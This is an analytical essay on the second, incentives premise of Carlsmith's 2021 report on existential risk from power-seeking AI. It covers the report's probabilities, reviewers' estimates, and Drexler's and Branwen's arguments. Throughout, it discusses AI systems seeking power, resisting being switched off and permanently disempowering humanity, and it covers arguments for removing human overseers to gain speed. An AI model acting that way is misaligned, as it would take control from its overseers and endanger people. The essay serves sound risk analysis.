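# How likely are strong incentives to build power-seeking-capable AI? The 80 percent estimate in Carlsmith's 2021 report and its reviewers' figures

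## The six-premise argument and its second premise

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Carlsmith made the report public in April 2021, while working on such risks at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It was part of a project there called "Worldview Investigations", but in the post announcing the draft, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described its views as rough, unstable and his own, not the institution's.

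The worry is that a system, whatever its objective, will usually do better with more money, computing power or influence, and worse if someone switches it off. A capable planner with the wrong objective may therefore have reason to gain power over people and resist their attempts to take it back. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively work against the people containing it, as such a system would.

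Carlsmith broke the case into six claims, put a probability on each, and multiplied them to get about 5%. The second claim, at 80%, is that there will be strong incentives to build power-seeking-capable AI once doing so is feasible. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate claims, so the 80% dates from 2021.

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he wanted a date that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see. His arguments mostly don't depend on the date, but he says that a later deadline would raise his probabilities.

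### What counts as an APS system

The argument centres on APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which must have all three properties.

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world when done at a high level. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. The system must be good enough to automate the tasks more or less fully. A system that was superhuman at hacking and hopeless at everything else could presumably qualify. Carlsmith avoids stronger notions such as superintelligence because he doesn't think the danger requires them, and he accepts that his definition includes some systems too weak to threaten humanity.

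Agentic planning means making plans and carrying them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The standard case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Carlsmith counts any system whose behaviour is close enough to planning that people can predict it by treating it as a planner, whatever its inner workings. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, counts, but a thermostat doesn't. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count either, if it isn't choosing its words to promote some objective.

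Strategic awareness concerns the model that the planner uses. The model has to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. As a loose test, Carlsmith suggests questions such as what would happen if the system had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A strategically aware system could answer these about as well as a person can, and would use the same knowledge when it made its plans. AlphaGo fails here, because its model ends at the edge of the Go board. It is a planner without strategic awareness. (Skill at Go confers no great power either, so it presumably lacks the first property too.)

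A collection of narrow systems can count as an APS system if the collection as a whole plans with strategic awareness, even if none of the individual systems plans anything by itself. This makes the second premise easier to satisfy than it would be if the term covered only unified agents.

An APS system, as Carlsmith defines it, must be able to work out what power would be useful for, but it need not seek power. Later premises cover whether such systems would seek it.

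### The six premises and their product

The table below paraphrases the premises and takes their short names from Carlsmith's post *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Each entry in the last column is the product of the figures up to and including that row.

| Premise | Claim, by 2070 | Carlsmith's figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
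| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build APS systems. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways if deployed are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways, with a large impact (say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them). | 65% | 13.5% |
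| 5. Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure after the first is a conditional probability: the probability of a claim on the assumption that other claims are true. Carlsmith marks the assumption with a vertical bar, so that "| (1)" after the second premise means "given that premise 1 is true". The rule for combining two claims A and B is

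P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

and the rule extends to a longer chain as long as every new figure assumes all the claims before it. For the six premises this gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

The 80% therefore applies only if APS systems are feasible by 2070, which Carlsmith gives a 65% chance. Together, the two estimates imply a 52% chance that the systems are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong, and a 13% chance that they are feasible but the incentives are not strong. Disagreement about the second premise concerns only the relative size of these two probabilities.

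A forecaster who reads the second premise as unconditional can easily count the doubt about feasibility twice. Suppose a forecaster who shares Carlsmith's views is asked whether there will be strong incentives to build APS systems by 2070. Assuming that nobody has much incentive to build what nobody can build, the natural answer is about 52%. If the forecaster then multiplies this by the 65% for feasibility, the result is about 34%, which is too low because the 52% already includes the doubt about feasibility.

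The second premise also affects the probabilities of the later premises. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises and leaves out incentives. Feasibility stays at 65%, alignment difficulty falls from 40% to 35%, and a single premise at 20% covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%, the same as his six-premise estimate. He explains the drop to 35% by saying that without strong incentives, a badly aligned system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy.

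With a little algebra the two versions give the figure that he would need for futures without strong incentives. If x is the probability of the third premise in those futures, then

0.35 = (0.80 × 0.40) + (0.20 × x),

which makes x 15%. Carlsmith never states this number, and figures as round as his can't support much precision. Still, 15% against 40% is a large gap. On his view strong incentives are part of what makes the third premise plausible, as well as being a hurdle that the argument has to clear. As a hurdle the premise is a low one: raising it from 80% to 100%, with everything else fixed, would only lift the final product to about 6.4%.

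### The wording of the second premise

The section of the report that assigns the probabilities words the second premise as "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems | (1)" and gives it 80%. The wording varies elsewhere in the report.

The introduction uses "build and deploy" where the later section uses "build". Carlsmith opens the chapter on incentives by asking whether the relevant actors will have strong incentives to develop APS systems, "especially on a widespread scale". In the next chapter, he takes the premise as granted and calls the incentives "significant". Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the six premises to a panel of superforecasters, people it recognises for their record on short-range questions. Its survey used "build" alone. Carlsmith describes that survey as very similar to the one his earlier reviewers completed.

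Carlsmith seems to treat these versions as interchangeable. In many futures they are, but in some cases that aren't especially far-fetched, one version would hold and another wouldn't. A defence ministry might badly want a strategic planner for its own isolated network but not want the technology to spread, which would satisfy "build" but fall well short of "widespread". A company might have good reason to build an APS system for research, then find that liability or regulation made it unprofitable to release, so "build" would hold but "build and deploy" would not. Anyone who answers the narrower question should give a lower probability, or at least no higher one. The later premises fit the narrower question better, since the fourth is explicitly about deployed systems.

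The word "strong" is a bigger problem, because Carlsmith sets no threshold for it in the second premise. For the fourth premise, he gives a rough yardstick of a trillion dollars in 2021 money and compares it with the cost of Hurricane Katrina. For the second, he doesn't specify a sum that developers would have to be willing to spend, a number of actors, or a share of economically valuable tasks for which an APS system would have to be the best tool. He also doesn't say how soon after feasibility the incentives would have to appear, beyond the general deadline of 2070.

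Carlsmith comes closest to giving a threshold when he describes how the premise could be false. He expects systems that lack one or more of the APS properties to play a key role in the economy whatever happens, but he writes that in the futures where the second premise fails, such systems are "basically the only game in town". Taken literally, this means the premise would fail only if APS systems had almost no place in the economy. A reader who started from the phrase "strong incentives" could easily require much more for the premise to be true. There is a wide range of cases in between, where APS systems do valuable work in a few niches while simpler systems do most of the rest. In these cases the premise would be true on the literal reading but false on the stricter one.

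Carlsmith also uses "incentives" in a special sense. Suppose people will pay a lot of money for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood. He would then say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants a table to be flammable and buyers would pay as much or more for one that resists fire.

Similarly, an AI firm may want only accurate predictions and not care whether the system producing them understands power. If the most efficient way to get those predictions is to build a strategically aware planner, the firm has an incentive to build an APS system in Carlsmith's sense. He uses "incentive" this broadly so that the premise covers cases where developers want planning and awareness because they are useful, as well as cases where these properties arise from the available training methods or as by-products of sophistication. The by-product case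 stretches the ordinary meaning of "incentive" quite far. Carlsmith allows that designers may be unable to tell whether a system has begun to plan, so a developer could have an "incentive" to build an APS system, and act on it, without ever knowing that it had built one.

Carlsmith repeats the table example in a footnote to his 80% estimate, so he is clearly using "incentives" in the broad sense. A forecaster who took the word in its everyday sense, as a desire for systems with these properties, would be judging a stronger claim.

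### Carlsmith's caveats about the numbers

Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly", and he doesn't think he has stated the premises precisely enough to "forecast" them in the sense that a prediction market would need. He gives the numbers anyway because he thinks a phrase like "significant risk" would be worse, since it would keep people from seeing where they disagree.

When Carlsmith assigned low-end and high-end probabilities to all the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also suspects that his surroundings influence his estimates, since most of the people he discusses these questions with are friends and colleagues who already worry about them. He says he tried to allow for this, though only hazily.

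Splitting the argument into premises may also bias the estimate. People may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the later ones as more independent than they are. They may avoid very high probabilities, in which case each added premise lowers the total. Critics call this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. The three-premise version was partly a check against it. So was a version that restates each premise as good news, in which the second premise becomes a 20% chance that there won't be strong incentives. Carlsmith doubts that either check does much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He adds that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to go wrong.

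The product is also a lower bound, even for catastrophes of this kind, because they could happen even if one of the premises were false. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone might build a dangerous APS system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two to the total for all such routes combined, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled".

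Carlsmith notes in a footnote that people who disagree about a premise may not have the same claim in mind, which makes their figures harder to compare. One person can apply their own reading of "strong" consistently throughout the argument. But two people who put 50% and 90% on the second premise may hold different views about the future of AI, or they may hold the same view and interpret "strong" differently. He thinks this ambiguity affects the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment less than it affects the probabilities of the individual premises.

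## How the report arrived at 80 percent

Carlsmith's 80 percent is an overall judgement rather than a calculation. He gives no formula for it and no separate weights for the arguments on either side. The estimate rests on one short chapter, so whether to agree with it depends on how convincing its arguments are.

Carlsmith assumes that there will be strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities in general. Few people would dispute this, since a machine that outdid the best humans at research or business strategy would be worth a great deal. He leaves open whether the machines that do this work will also be planners with strategic awareness. If a collection of narrow predictors can find new drugs as cheaply as an APS system can, a drug company has no particular reason to build the APS system. General arguments about the economic value of AI therefore give very little support to the second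 premise, because non-APS systems (those that lack at least one of the three properties) might supply all of that value.

### Why developers might build APS systems

Carlsmith thinks the best reason to expect APS systems is that they would be useful. Much of what people want done, such as running a successful experiment or selling a product, involves choosing actions that will reach a goal, based on a model of what leads to what. Planning helps most when the situation is new and there is little room for trial and error, as when a company enters a foreign market.

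Business, politics and war also involve other people, who can help or obstruct a plan. A system that plans a product launch has to account for what a regulator could block and what a large customer could demand. Doing so takes knowledge about power, and a system with that knowledge is close to understanding what more power would do for its own plans. It is hard to see how a developer could get a very good planner for such tasks without also getting strategic awareness.

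Carlsmith suspects that planning would still be useful in systems that only give information and leave the acting to people. A system that forecasts events, for example, might do better if it planned what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. Under his definition, a system that can only answer questions can still count as an agentic planner.

His next reason concerns the available techniques. Suppose a firm wants to automate thousands of different office tasks but has very few training examples for most of them. Training a separate system for each task would be slow, if it was possible at all. It may be cheaper to train one system broadly, so that it learns how the world works in general, and then fine-tune it with a little further training on each task. Carlsmith can imagine the best broad training producing planners, for instance if it put many agents in a shared environment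 and rewarded them for success. As with the flammable table, the firm would then have planners doing every task, including those that don't need planning.

Strategic awareness may be even harder to leave out. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes writing about politics, money and computer security. Carlsmith says only that such training seems a poor way to limit what a system understands about its strategic situation, and he is surely right.

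Finally, the properties might appear as by-products as systems become more sophisticated. A system trained only to predict text might become good enough at it that it makes and executes plans internally, whether or not its developer notices. A system might also infer strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless to the people who supplied it. Or several systems might interact in unforeseen ways and start to behave like an agent.

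The by-product argument isn't very independent of the usefulness argument, though. Carlsmith says that planning and broad world-models are more likely to arise as by-products the more useful they are, because training tends to find whatever works. If planning is of little use for a task, training is less likely to produce it by accident. The argument from available techniques is more independent, since a training method could produce planners cheaply even where planning wasn't useful.

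Some made-up numbers show how little these other reasons need to contribute. If usefulness alone gave a 75% chance of strong incentives, the other reasons would have to succeed in only a fifth of the remaining cases to bring the total to 80%:

0.75 + (0.25 × 0.20) = 0.80.

Carlsmith offers no such breakdown. But he says it would be "a substantial source of comfort" to learn that APS systems weren't uniquely useful, which suggests that he doesn't think the other reasons are enough to support the premise by themselves.

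### Why they might build something else

Against this, Carlsmith lists five considerations, which he draws largely from an unpublished document by Ben Garfinkel.

Many tasks don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level AI systems performed them in 2021. Carlsmith's examples are translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond to something. Most of the work involved in advanced capabilities may turn out to be like this. But classifying proteins is only a small part of scientific research, and none of the examples looks much like military strategy. Someone who relies on them has to explain how the rest of research and strategy could be broken down into tasks that don't need planning or strategic awareness either.

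Highly specialised AI systems may be useful without much need for a broad picture of the world, much as a factory gets a lot out of workers who each do one thing. But somebody or something has to coordinate the specialised systems, and Carlsmith notes that the combined system might plan even if its parts don't.

He also points to the AI systems of his time, which he thought lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. This could be evidence about which systems will matter most economically. I think the evidence is weak, and Carlsmith partly discounts it, because developers can only build what they know how to build. The second premise assumes that APS systems are feasible, so we can infer little about demand for them from their absence when they weren't.

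Developers have since tried to make their systems agentic because doing so makes business sense, according to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It.

The remaining considerations are reasons not to build these systems. If planning and strategic awareness make a system dangerous, developers have a reason to prefer other systems. Some developers may also not want to create a system with these properties if its own interests matter morally. Carlsmith doubts that either reason would restrain everyone, since some developers will be less cautious than others and many people could ignore the moral question. Still, he accepts that a naive look at incentives can mislead. In a later chapter he says that, looking ahead from 1950, he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further and be used more than they had been by 2021. He adds that accidents helped greatly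 reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that people have held back from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

Carlsmith does not mention danger or moral concern when he explains his 20%. This is partly because he counts the fear of regulation, liability and public backlash under the third premise, where it makes a doubtful system less attractive to deploy. A forecaster who counted that fear under the second premise would give a figure below 80% even if they agreed with Carlsmith about the future. They would then have to avoid counting it again under the third premise.

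### The company made of modules

In Carlsmith's example, a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning uses several systems, none of which is an APS system. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. Another generates plans that score well on this prediction. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into sub-tasks and assigns them to other systems.

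Together, these systems choose actions by their expected results and then carry them out, which is agentic planning on Carlsmith's definition. The company designed the whole arrangement to plan, even though none of the systems is individually trying to raise the company's earnings. The earnings predictor, for example, would forecast the results of a ruinous plan as readily as those of a good one.

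Carlsmith says the combination is also strategically aware. A good earnings predictor would have to represent what would happen if the company bought its main supplier or won over a regulator. If the combination also plans better than the best human executives, it has all three properties and is an APS system.

A preference for modular design therefore isn't by itself a reason to doubt the second premise, which could be true even if nobody builds a single giant planner. Modularity counts against the premise only if the whole system, as well as its parts, fails to meet the definition. This would happen if the company ran hundreds of specialised systems for payroll, translation and quality control that never fed into a common plan, or if it built the earnings predictor and left the decisions to its executives.

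The case with the executives depends on what they do. Carlsmith counts an agent-like system as human if people are a central part of it, as they are in present-day corporations, so a company whose executives weigh the options still counts as human. If they approve whatever the software proposes, they seem to make little difference, and Carlsmith says much the same about any human role that doesn't meaningfully constrain the system. He also thinks it plausible that companies will drift in this direction, because as the software gets faster and more sophisticated, the people in the process slow it down more, and the pressure to automate their part grows.

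### What the 20% stands for

The remaining 20% mainly reflects Carlsmith's view that the combination of planning and strategic awareness may not be that useful or necessary for many tasks, including tasks that seem obviously to require it. Collections of modular or highly specialised systems might perform these tasks without together forming an APS system. Neural networks might also perform them without planning or strategic awareness in any sense that would help people predict their behaviour. In either case, non-APS systems would be "basically the only game in town", even though APS systems were possible and affordable.

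Carlsmith takes this seriously because he distrusts intuitions of the form "task X requires capability Y". People plan using a big-picture model of their situation, and they know human methods best. But the process that shapes AI systems may be very different from human evolution, so it may find other methods. His impression is that claims of the form "humans use Y to do X, so an AI will need Y too" have a quite poor track record.

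As evidence, Carlsmith gives a handful of cases in which a task may take less planning or understanding than one might expect. Language models like OpenAI's GPT-3 had begun to write complex code, which one might have expected to take high-level planning, but it was unclear whether they planned. It was also unclear whether DeepMind's AlphaStar planned, though it played the strategy game StarCraft with complex and flexible strategies over long stretches. The self-driving cars of 2021 had little general understanding of what was going on around them, though one might have expected them to need a good deal. He also mentions squirrels, which bury nuts for the winter but may not be planning for it.

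These cases support caution, but they are weaker than they first appear. For code and StarCraft, Carlsmith says only that nobody knew whether the systems were planning. If they were, the original intuition would have been correct. Driving is the clearest case, but self-driving cars lack strategic awareness, not planning, as far as he understands them. Driving also confers no great power, so it isn't among the tasks that matter for the premise. None of this refutes him, since a 20% doubt doesn't need much evidence. But nobody can determine from these cases whether the right figure is 20%, 10% or 40%.

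### Drexler's services and Branwen's agents

Carlsmith's chapter cites two earlier works that support opposite conclusions. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that practical incentives to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as agents are surprisingly weak. People value AI systems for the services they provide, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. If developers can automate the development of new services, they can supply any service on demand without building one general agent to perform them all. He called this model comprehensive AI services.

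Engineering design is one of his examples. One component talks with the client, another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications, and a third proposes designs, simulates them and scores the results. Human engineers already organise the work in roughly this way, and combining it all in a single agent wouldn't remove any of the steps.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that agents will beat tools, which only supply information for people to act on, partly because human involvement limits speed. If a person takes up a share h of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. A human overseer who accounts for half the delay in a trading system therefore limits any speedup to a factor of two, however fast the software gets. The incentive to remove the overseer grows as the rest of the system gets faster.

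Branwen also claims that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns more when it can choose its own data and experiments. AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict the moves in human games, and then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Branwen also gives a short general proof that an agent can do anything a tool can do and sometimes more, because it can always choose not to act. As Branwen admits, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also leaves out that agents can be harder to build and can need much more computation to train, which Branwen grants elsewhere in the essay.

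Drexler partly accepts the point about speed. He expects competition to lead people to give AI systems control in missile guidance and financial trading. But he thinks people can set goals for research on AI technology and monitor the results from outside the process without slowing it down. He also thinks quality matters much more than speed in high-level strategy, and that a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well offer excellent options, from which a leader in a hurry could choose in moments.

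Whether that works depends on what the human choice adds. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing, but people still contributed a lot by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and people did better when they left the programs' moves alone. If business strategy is like chess, a company that lets its executives choose will lose to one that doesn't. But unlike chess, which has a fixed objective, strategy often involves deciding what the objective should be. Drexler's argument is much stronger for those decisions than for decisions about how to make the most money.

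Neither author is writing about quite the same thing as Carlsmith. The agents Drexler thinks unnecessary are mostly self-modifying systems with open-ended goals, but Carlsmith points out that an APS system needn't be self-improving or unbounded. Drexler's own model includes stable, task-focused agents among the services. A system that negotiated for a company and understood well who had leverage over whom could be both a service in Drexler's terms and an APS system in Carlsmith's. Someone could therefore accept most of what Drexler says and still think the second premise likely.

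Branwen's notion of agency is much broader than Carlsmith's. It includes a neural network that chooses which part of an image to examine more closely, which requires no understanding of power. Branwen counts AlphaGo as an agent, but it fails Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness. The argument that agents learn better is therefore a reason to expect more planning, but little reason to expect strategic awareness. The economic argument supports the premise more directly, because a system that replaced an executive or a general would have to understand the people it dealt with.

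*Reframing Superintelligence* also drew criticism before Carlsmith wrote. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post that followed several conversations with Drexler, calls his ideas important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions. Drexler thinks that, despite weak practical incentives, someone will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people dream of achieving AGI and advanced AI services would make building them easier.

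## The estimates of the twelve invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy invited reviewers to assess Carlsmith's draft and give their own probabilities for its premises. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) presented the first ten reviews on 16 December, along with some replies and a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. Carlsmith added a review by Eli Lifland in October 2022 and one by Ben Levinstein in July 2023. An academic economist who works on AI also reviewed the draft but declined to make the review public in that format.

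The reviewers answered a standard questionnaire that followed the report chapter by chapter. The part on incentives listed Carlsmith's three reasons to expect APS systems (usefulness, available techniques and by-products of sophistication). Reviewers said whether they found these reasons persuasive and, if not, why not. They then gave a rough probability that "there will be strong incentives to build APS systems" by 2070, conditional on feasibility.

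Carlsmith's counterarguments didn't appear next to the question, though they were in the chapter the reviewers had been asked to read. Leaving them out may have raised the figures slightly. Reviewers could also answer briefly and were asked to explain only if they weren't persuaded, so those who agreed had little reason to write much.

The questionnaire cleared up some of the ambiguity in the premise. A footnote repeated the example of the flammable tables, so reviewers could see that Carlsmith meant "incentives" broadly, and the question explicitly stated that they should assume feasibility. But the questionnaire gave no threshold for "strong".

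The instructions presented a probability as a preference between bets. If you would rather win $10,000 on one face of a ten-sided die than on some event, you think the event is less than 10% likely. So a reviewer at 80% should be equally happy to bet on strong incentives or on the die landing on one of eight chosen faces. That comparison is hard to make when nobody has said what would win the bet on strong incentives. According to the instructions, the claims were imprecise, and reviewers needed to give only a "loose sense" of where they stood.

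### The figures

The figures below come from Carlsmith's summary of the reviews. The fourth column is the joint probability of the first two premises, which is the feasibility figure multiplied by the incentives figure.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives, given feasibility | Both | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 20% | December 2021 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 24% | December 2021 |
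| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 69% | December 2021 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 49% | July 2023 |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 59% | October 2022 |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 33% | December 2021 |
| Nate Soares | 85% | none given | – | December 2021 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 44% | December 2021 |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 15% | December 2021 |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 8% | December 2021 |
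| Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team | 90% | 50% | 45% | December 2021 |
| Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist | over 99% (unclear) | 50% | about 50% | December 2021 |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 80% | 52% | April 2021 |

Soares gave no figure for incentives because he rearranged the argument so that they were no longer a separate step. The other eleven reviewers' estimates range from 20% to 90%, with a median of 80%, the same as Carlsmith's. Two are above 80%, four are at 80% and five are below.

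The reviewers' median matches Carlsmith's 80%, but one lower estimate could have changed that. Five reviewers gave figures below 80%, so in ascending order the median is the first of the four 80% estimates. If any one of those four had said 60% instead, the median would have been 65%. The mean is about 67%, though Thorstad's 20% lowers it considerably.

Nine of the eleven reviewers put the joint probability of feasibility and incentives below Carlsmith's 52%, and the median of the eleven is 44%. Four of the nine share his 80% estimate for incentives, so their joint figures are lower only because they gave feasibility a lower probability.

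These four are also the only reviewers who clearly thought feasibility less likely than Carlsmith did. Among the five who seem to have thought it more likely and gave an incentives figure, the median for incentives is only 50%. The pattern might be chance in so small a group. It also depends on how one reads Anonymous 2's feasibility figure, which Carlsmith found ambiguous because it may mean more than 99% or more than 0.99%.

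But the pattern would make sense if the reviewers had different systems in mind. A reviewer who imagines a very sophisticated strategist will tend to think that it is hard to build and that everybody would want one, while a reviewer who sets a lower bar for an APS system will find it easier to believe that developers can build one but may be less sure that it would beat the alternatives. If so, the reviewers disagree about the second premise partly because they mean different things by "APS system".

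Another possible explanation for the low figures is that some reviewers counted their doubts about feasibility twice, despite the wording of the question. The six who gave 80% or more can't have done this consistently, because each put incentives above feasibility, which makes little sense unless they were assuming feasibility. The other five each put incentives below feasibility, so they may have counted their doubts twice.

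If the five reviewers did double count, dividing each one's figure by their feasibility figure would correct the error. Levinstein's 65% would become 87% and Nanda's 50% would become 77%, but Anonymous 1's figure would only rise to 56% and Thorstad's to 27%. Anonymous 2's would hardly change, if the feasibility figure does mean more than 99%. The median would still be 80%. So double counting could explain the moderate doubts, but not Thorstad's.

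### Two routes to 80 percent

Only Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel have clear arguments on record about why planning systems would or wouldn't be worth building. They give the same estimate but disagree about the reason for it.

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found all three of Carlsmith's reasons persuasive and put the most weight on usefulness. He also made his own argument, that it was quite plausible AI could produce explosive economic growth only through APS systems. "Mere" oracles, which answer questions and leave people to act on the answers, might well complement human labour without replacing it. An oracle that doubles an engineer's output still needs an engineer, so the supply of engineers continues to limit growth unless a system can do the engineer's whole job. If only APS systems can remove that limit, the incentives to build them would be extremely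 large.

This is more than the premise needs, since an APS system could easily be worth building without transforming the economy. Aschenbrenner also calls it plausible that explosive growth needs APS systems, but he doesn't answer the main question, which is why a collection of simpler systems couldn't replace the engineer too.

Elsewhere in the review, Aschenbrenner argued that people would have plenty of narrow AI systems and language models with which to fight off a misaligned APS system. Carlsmith was less sure. He thought the ability to plan and understand what is going on might make APS systems systematically better than narrow ones at science, strategy, persuasion and other tasks that bring power. He called this highly plausible but not guaranteed, and noted that if it were false, the incentives premise and the later premises would all be weaker.

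Aschenbrenner's two views are consistent, since a narrow system might be excellent at defending a computer network but useless at running a company. But the more tasks on which someone expects narrow systems to match APS systems, the less reason they have to expect developers to pay for APS systems. An optimist who relies heavily on narrow systems for defence should probably put the probability of strong incentives below 80%.

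In his answers to the same form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel agreed with Carlsmith's conclusion, but the main argument he found compelling was "available techniques". He doubted that planners are inherently more useful than other systems, because in principle a system can learn any useful behaviour from experience alone. AlphaGo, for instance, simulates sequences of moves before it plays, but Garfinkel argued that a version without this ability could become just as strong if it had enough games to learn from.

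Garfinkel expected that in many fields it would be extremely difficult to give an AI system enough real experience. A system can't launch millions of products or fight millions of wars to find out what works, as it can play millions of games of Go. He also expected that it would be impractical for programmers to write a good simulation of every field by hand. Developers would therefore gain a lot by letting AI systems use simulations that were at least partly AI-generated. He thought it natural to call such systems planners.

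He was less convinced that planning would appear as a by-product. He suspected that neural networks that pass information straight through from input to output could become indefinitely sophisticated without ever planning. Networks that feed their own earlier states back in might be different. He wrote that the most relevant evidence would be models that perform dramatically better when they have more "time to think".

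Carlsmith replied that Garfinkel was treating planning as a way for a system to learn what to do, whereas he was interested in the planning that a trained system does when it faces a decision. He thought that some tasks basically require the second kind, which was why he stressed usefulness. For example, a system might land on an unfamiliar planet and have a fixed time to build a working car from whatever materials it finds. It is hard to see how it could succeed without modelling its surroundings, predicting what its actions would do and choosing among them.

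This disagreement doesn't much affect the second premise. Both men expect a developer with a limited budget to get better results from a planner, and under Carlsmith's definition that is enough for an incentive. If developers could easily give a system realistic practice at almost any task, Garfinkel's main reason for favoring a planner would be much weaker, but Carlsmith's would still apply to tasks as new as the car on the strange planet. Garfinkel later commented on the published reviews that he and Carlsmith still hadn't managed to understand each other's views on planning.

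### How Garfinkel would redraw the definition

Garfinkel's 80% also depends on a definition he wanted to change. He pointed out that many of the tasks Carlsmith lists as advanced capabilities, such as engineering, are done by large networks of people and machines. Thousands of people with different skills have worked on the International Space Station, along with many separate pieces of software. Garfinkel expected AI systems doing this kind of work to be significantly modular. He suggested that it might make sense to define APS systems to exclude a loose network of thousands of separate models.

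He gave no figure for the premise under the narrower definition, but it would presumably be below 80%, because some of the futures he considered likely would no longer qualify. Carlsmith hesitated to narrow the definition because he worried that people would then dismiss the whole argument on the grounds that AI will be modular, when modularity might only make some of the problems easier. But he agreed that there was more reason for optimism if a tendency to seek power arose only from the way many systems interact.

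Another of Garfinkel's suggestions would have made the premise easier to satisfy. He proposed calling something an APS system if it can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that this would include systems that generate plans without using them to pursue any objective. Developers might have strong incentives to build such a planning adviser, and under Carlsmith's definition its success would be a reason to doubt the premise.

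Garfinkel's overall estimate of the risk is 0.4%, so he clearly doesn't think that wanting APS systems leads directly to disaster. One of his examples is a human couch potato, who makes plans (he considers going to the gym, then decides to stay in) and understands what power is, but has no great ambitions. Garfinkel thought it might be fairly easy to train AI systems to be similarly unthreatening. Carlsmith accepted that a couch potato is a strategically aware planner, but thought the hard part was building one that also outperforms people at science, hacking and military strategy.

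### The highest and lowest figures

There is much less on record about the reasons for the other nine figures. Carlsmith's summary lists an objection to the definition for Lifland, Thorstad and Anonymous 2, and an objection about demand for Anonymous 1. It contains no argument about incentives for Kokotajlo, Levinstein, Nanda, Tarsney or Wallace, but they may have had some, since the summary covers only the reviewers' main objections.

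Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave 90%, the highest figure. Carlsmith summarizes Kokotajlo's view as "Incentives highly likely" and notes that Lifland's probability is higher than his own. Lifland's general complaint about splitting the risk into premises would push the number up. He argued that it makes people think about what a particular system or developer will do and lose sight of how many developers there will be. He also thought that people avoid very high probabilities because such numbers seem overconfident.

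Lifland was writing about how hard it is to stop every developer from deploying a dangerous system, and his point applies only partly to incentives. More developers mean more chances that at least one has a use for an APS system. But those chances are far from independent, because if planning is of little use to one company, it will probably be of little use to its competitors.

In any case, going from 80% to 90% would only raise Carlsmith's own total from 5.1% to 5.8%.

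Thorstad, a philosopher, gave 20%, and no other reviewer went below 50%. Of the objections Carlsmith lists for him, the closest to this premise is a request for more clarity about agentic planning and about how broad a system's strategic awareness has to be. A system that plans a company's deliveries, for example, has to know about drivers, customers and closed roads. If that is enough awareness of power, a lot of valuable software will qualify. If the system also has to understand what it could gain by deceiving the company or influencing a government, most delivery planning can be done without that understanding, and a low figure is easier to defend. This could be why Thorstad gave 20%, but that is only a guess, because the summary doesn't connect his request to his estimate.

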